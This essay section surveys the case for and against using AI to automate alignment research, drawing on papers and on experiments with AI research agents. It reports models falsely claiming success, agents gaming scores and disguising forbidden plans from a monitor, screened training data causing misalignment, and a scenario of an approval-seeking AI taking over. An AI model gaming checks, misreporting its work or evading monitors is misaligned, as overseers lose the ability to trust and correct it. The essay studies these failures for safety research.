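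In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book for saying almost nothing about the possibility that researchers will have time to gain experience with fairly powerful AI before superintelligence arrives. A critic replies in *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* that companies don't expect to solve the alignment problem themselves, don't know how hard it is, and are relying on a technique nobody has ever used. This is a reason for caution, but it applies to every other plan too, since nobody has aligned a superintelligence by any method.

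Carlsmith suggests that AI systems that fall short of an alignment MVP might still produce evidence that the problem is too hard for this approach. Governments would then have a better reason to stop the development of superintelligence, or to wait for a way to enhance human researchers.

### Research that is wrong but convincing

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe how the plan could fail even if no AI is scheming. In their account, each generation of AI helps produce a safety assessment that estimates the probability that the next isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the new AI, which then helps assess its own successor. The danger is that an assessment could convince everyone and still be badly wrong.

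People make such mistakes without help from AI. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905. In most sciences, being wrong for a while is tolerable because later experiments correct the mistake, but alignment researchers who wrongly approve a dangerous AI may not get to run another experiment.

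Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find than a person's. Training on reviewers' approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some of the remaining errors may be unlike anything a person would do. For instance, an agent might choose a file name that reveals to the model under study that it is being tested. Later research may also rest on concepts that no person can follow. Existing models already misreport their work. When given impossible coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

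Correct papers can also lead to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI is scheming. Ten papers test it, and each would certainly clear a harmless AI but has only a 50% chance of clearing a schemer. If the papers are independent and all ten clear the AI, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a theory behind all ten papers is false, and that if it is false, they would all clear any schemer. The chance that the AI is scheming then falls only to about 9%. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would hardly change that figure.

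This is a problem for Christiano's method as well as for OpenAI's plan. Amplification and AI debate break a hard question into easier ones, whose answers must then be combined. That is simple when the answers form a logical argument, but much harder when each is a probability and nobody knows how far they depend on one another. Some of the smaller questions also remain matters of judgment, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. Dividing the work still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows whether they do for this kind of research.

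Developers could also train an AI on related tasks that people can grade, and hope its skill carries over. For example, an AI that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the AI learns to repeat their faults, and people who can't recognize a good new test won't notice the problem.

Screening what an AI produces also has limits. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

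Careful checking might catch many errors, but it takes time. A commenter on *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* found that language models made so many hard-to-spot mistakes in proofs that they often seemed to slow the work down. The commenter thought AI was unlikely to speed up alignment research more than threefold, far less than Leike's hundredfold. Another replied that better tools could make the checking much faster. Both were guessing, and models have since become far better at proofs. Slow checking remains a concern for research that no program can verify.

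In a comment, Carlsmith restated another critic's view that developers will automate long projects by training AI to seek people's eventual approval. On this view, the training produces good-looking work in most fields until the AI takes over to secure the approval for itself. Developers can't train this failure away because they can't penalize an AI after it has taken over. The argument is weaker against an approval-directed agent, but even that agent could write research that its overseer wrongly finds convincing.

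### Experiments with AI researchers

Anthropic tested how well its models do alignment research when a program can score the results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents one open problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, later that year, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten kinds of misbehavior to reduce, including deception, flattery and the pursuit of power. They also had one Claude model help align another.

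| Task | Comparison | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Train a strong model using a weaker model's answers | Two people recovered 23% of the lost performance in seven days | 97% after five days |
| Reduce seven kinds of misbehavior in small models | 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers | A better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average |
| Align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% on an automated audit after Anthropic's full training | 65% after about 60 hours |

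The task in the first row imitates people overseeing an AI smarter than they are. A weak model labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. Recovering 23% of the difference would bring the strong model to 64.6%, and recovering 97% would bring it to 79.4%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

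The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed a single answer, submitted the set again and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers therefore tested two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. The best method worked for both mathematics and code, while the other failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods in Anthropic's own training of a much larger model, it made no clear difference.

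The people in the second row each had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't see the result and improve it, while the agents picked the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct contest. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 the team paid each researcher. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

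The agents' methods also reduced misbehavior on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But for five of the ten kinds of misbehavior, the methods lowered the models' scores for following instructions by 9.5 to 12 points. These drops were too small for the researchers' check to reject the methods.

In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 helped align a slightly more capable model, as bootstrapping requires. It came close to the result of Anthropic's full training with only about 2,400 training examples. However, the more capable model had already received some alignment training, and its score came from another AI that invented test situations and judged the replies. The experiment shows that a weaker AI can improve a stronger one's behavior on an audit, but not that the stronger one would behave well in situations the audit didn't cover.

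Chen and colleagues also limited their agents to approved actions. Before an agent could train a small model, a monitor had to approve its code, and the monitor rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model. The agents did well despite these limits. The researchers later found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan, but none of the disguised plans ranked near the top. These results are encouraging, although the monitor was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, and could have missed the same things they did.

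### When nobody has the answer

In these experiments, a score measured how good each method was, so the monitor only had to recognize a few specific kinds of cheating. Chen and colleagues chose such problems partly because fixes could be tested with a benchmark instead of relying on a person's fallible judgment.

The dilemma concerns the research for which nobody has such a benchmark. A program can measure whether a model lies less often on a test, but people still have to judge whether the test would reveal a lie from a much more capable model, and whether they have overlooked some other danger. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing evaluations. If it does, people will still have to do the part of the work that depends most on judgment.

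AI that is good at measurable problems could still raise G indirectly. Wen and colleagues chose the problem of training strong models under weak supervision because a general method for doing so would help people oversee research they can't fully evaluate. That method would need to work where no answer key exists, but their agents had a score to guide them throughout.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to test judgment directly. Researchers could give non-experts AI help with a question that only experts can grade, then see whether they reach the right conclusion. Or they could hide errors in a collection of papers and have another team look for them with AI help. Such experiments would come closer to measuring G than higher benchmark scores would, but they would only cover questions that some expert can answer, not those that no one can.

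### The same systems speed up dangerous AI

Leike acknowledged another difficulty in a March 2022 post, which *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes. An AI that can do alignment research is probably similar to one that can further speed up AI development. Both jobs involve writing code, running experiments and training models.

AI development may also be easier to automate than alignment research. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* pointed out that companies can ultimately measure progress in capability by revenue or by the production of chips and electricity, while people have to rely on their own faulty judgment to assess alignment. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable, but they might not get another chance if they fail to align a very powerful system.

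Suppose it takes 12 months to build the next generation of AI and 18 months to learn how to make it safe. A careful company has to wait six months, during which a careless rival gets half a generation ahead. If AI makes development ten times faster and alignment research three times faster, development takes 1.2 months and alignment research takes six. The careful company's wait falls to 4.8 months, but the rival gets four generations ahead in that time.

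Carlsmith finds some comfort in that poor evaluation also holds back other research, which gives companies a commercial reason to improve it. But AI development has easily measured goals, and if it speeds up first, the improvement may come too late. Redwood expects additional thinking, relative to additional computing power, to help alignment research more than capability research. If that is right, the tax should fall as AI makes thinking more abundant, though this doesn't guarantee that safety will keep pace.

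Refusing to use AI for alignment research wouldn't remove the danger, because companies already use AI to build better AI. But *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* warns that the plan to use AI for alignment gives companies a way to reassure worried people while racing ahead, and that most companies wouldn't spend the crucial period on safety.

For this reason, Carlsmith considers restraint in building more capable AI extremely important even if alignment research can be automated. A short delay is more useful when AI can do research during it. An AI that works 30 times as fast as a person could do two and a half years of research in one month, though the people judging it would still have only that month.
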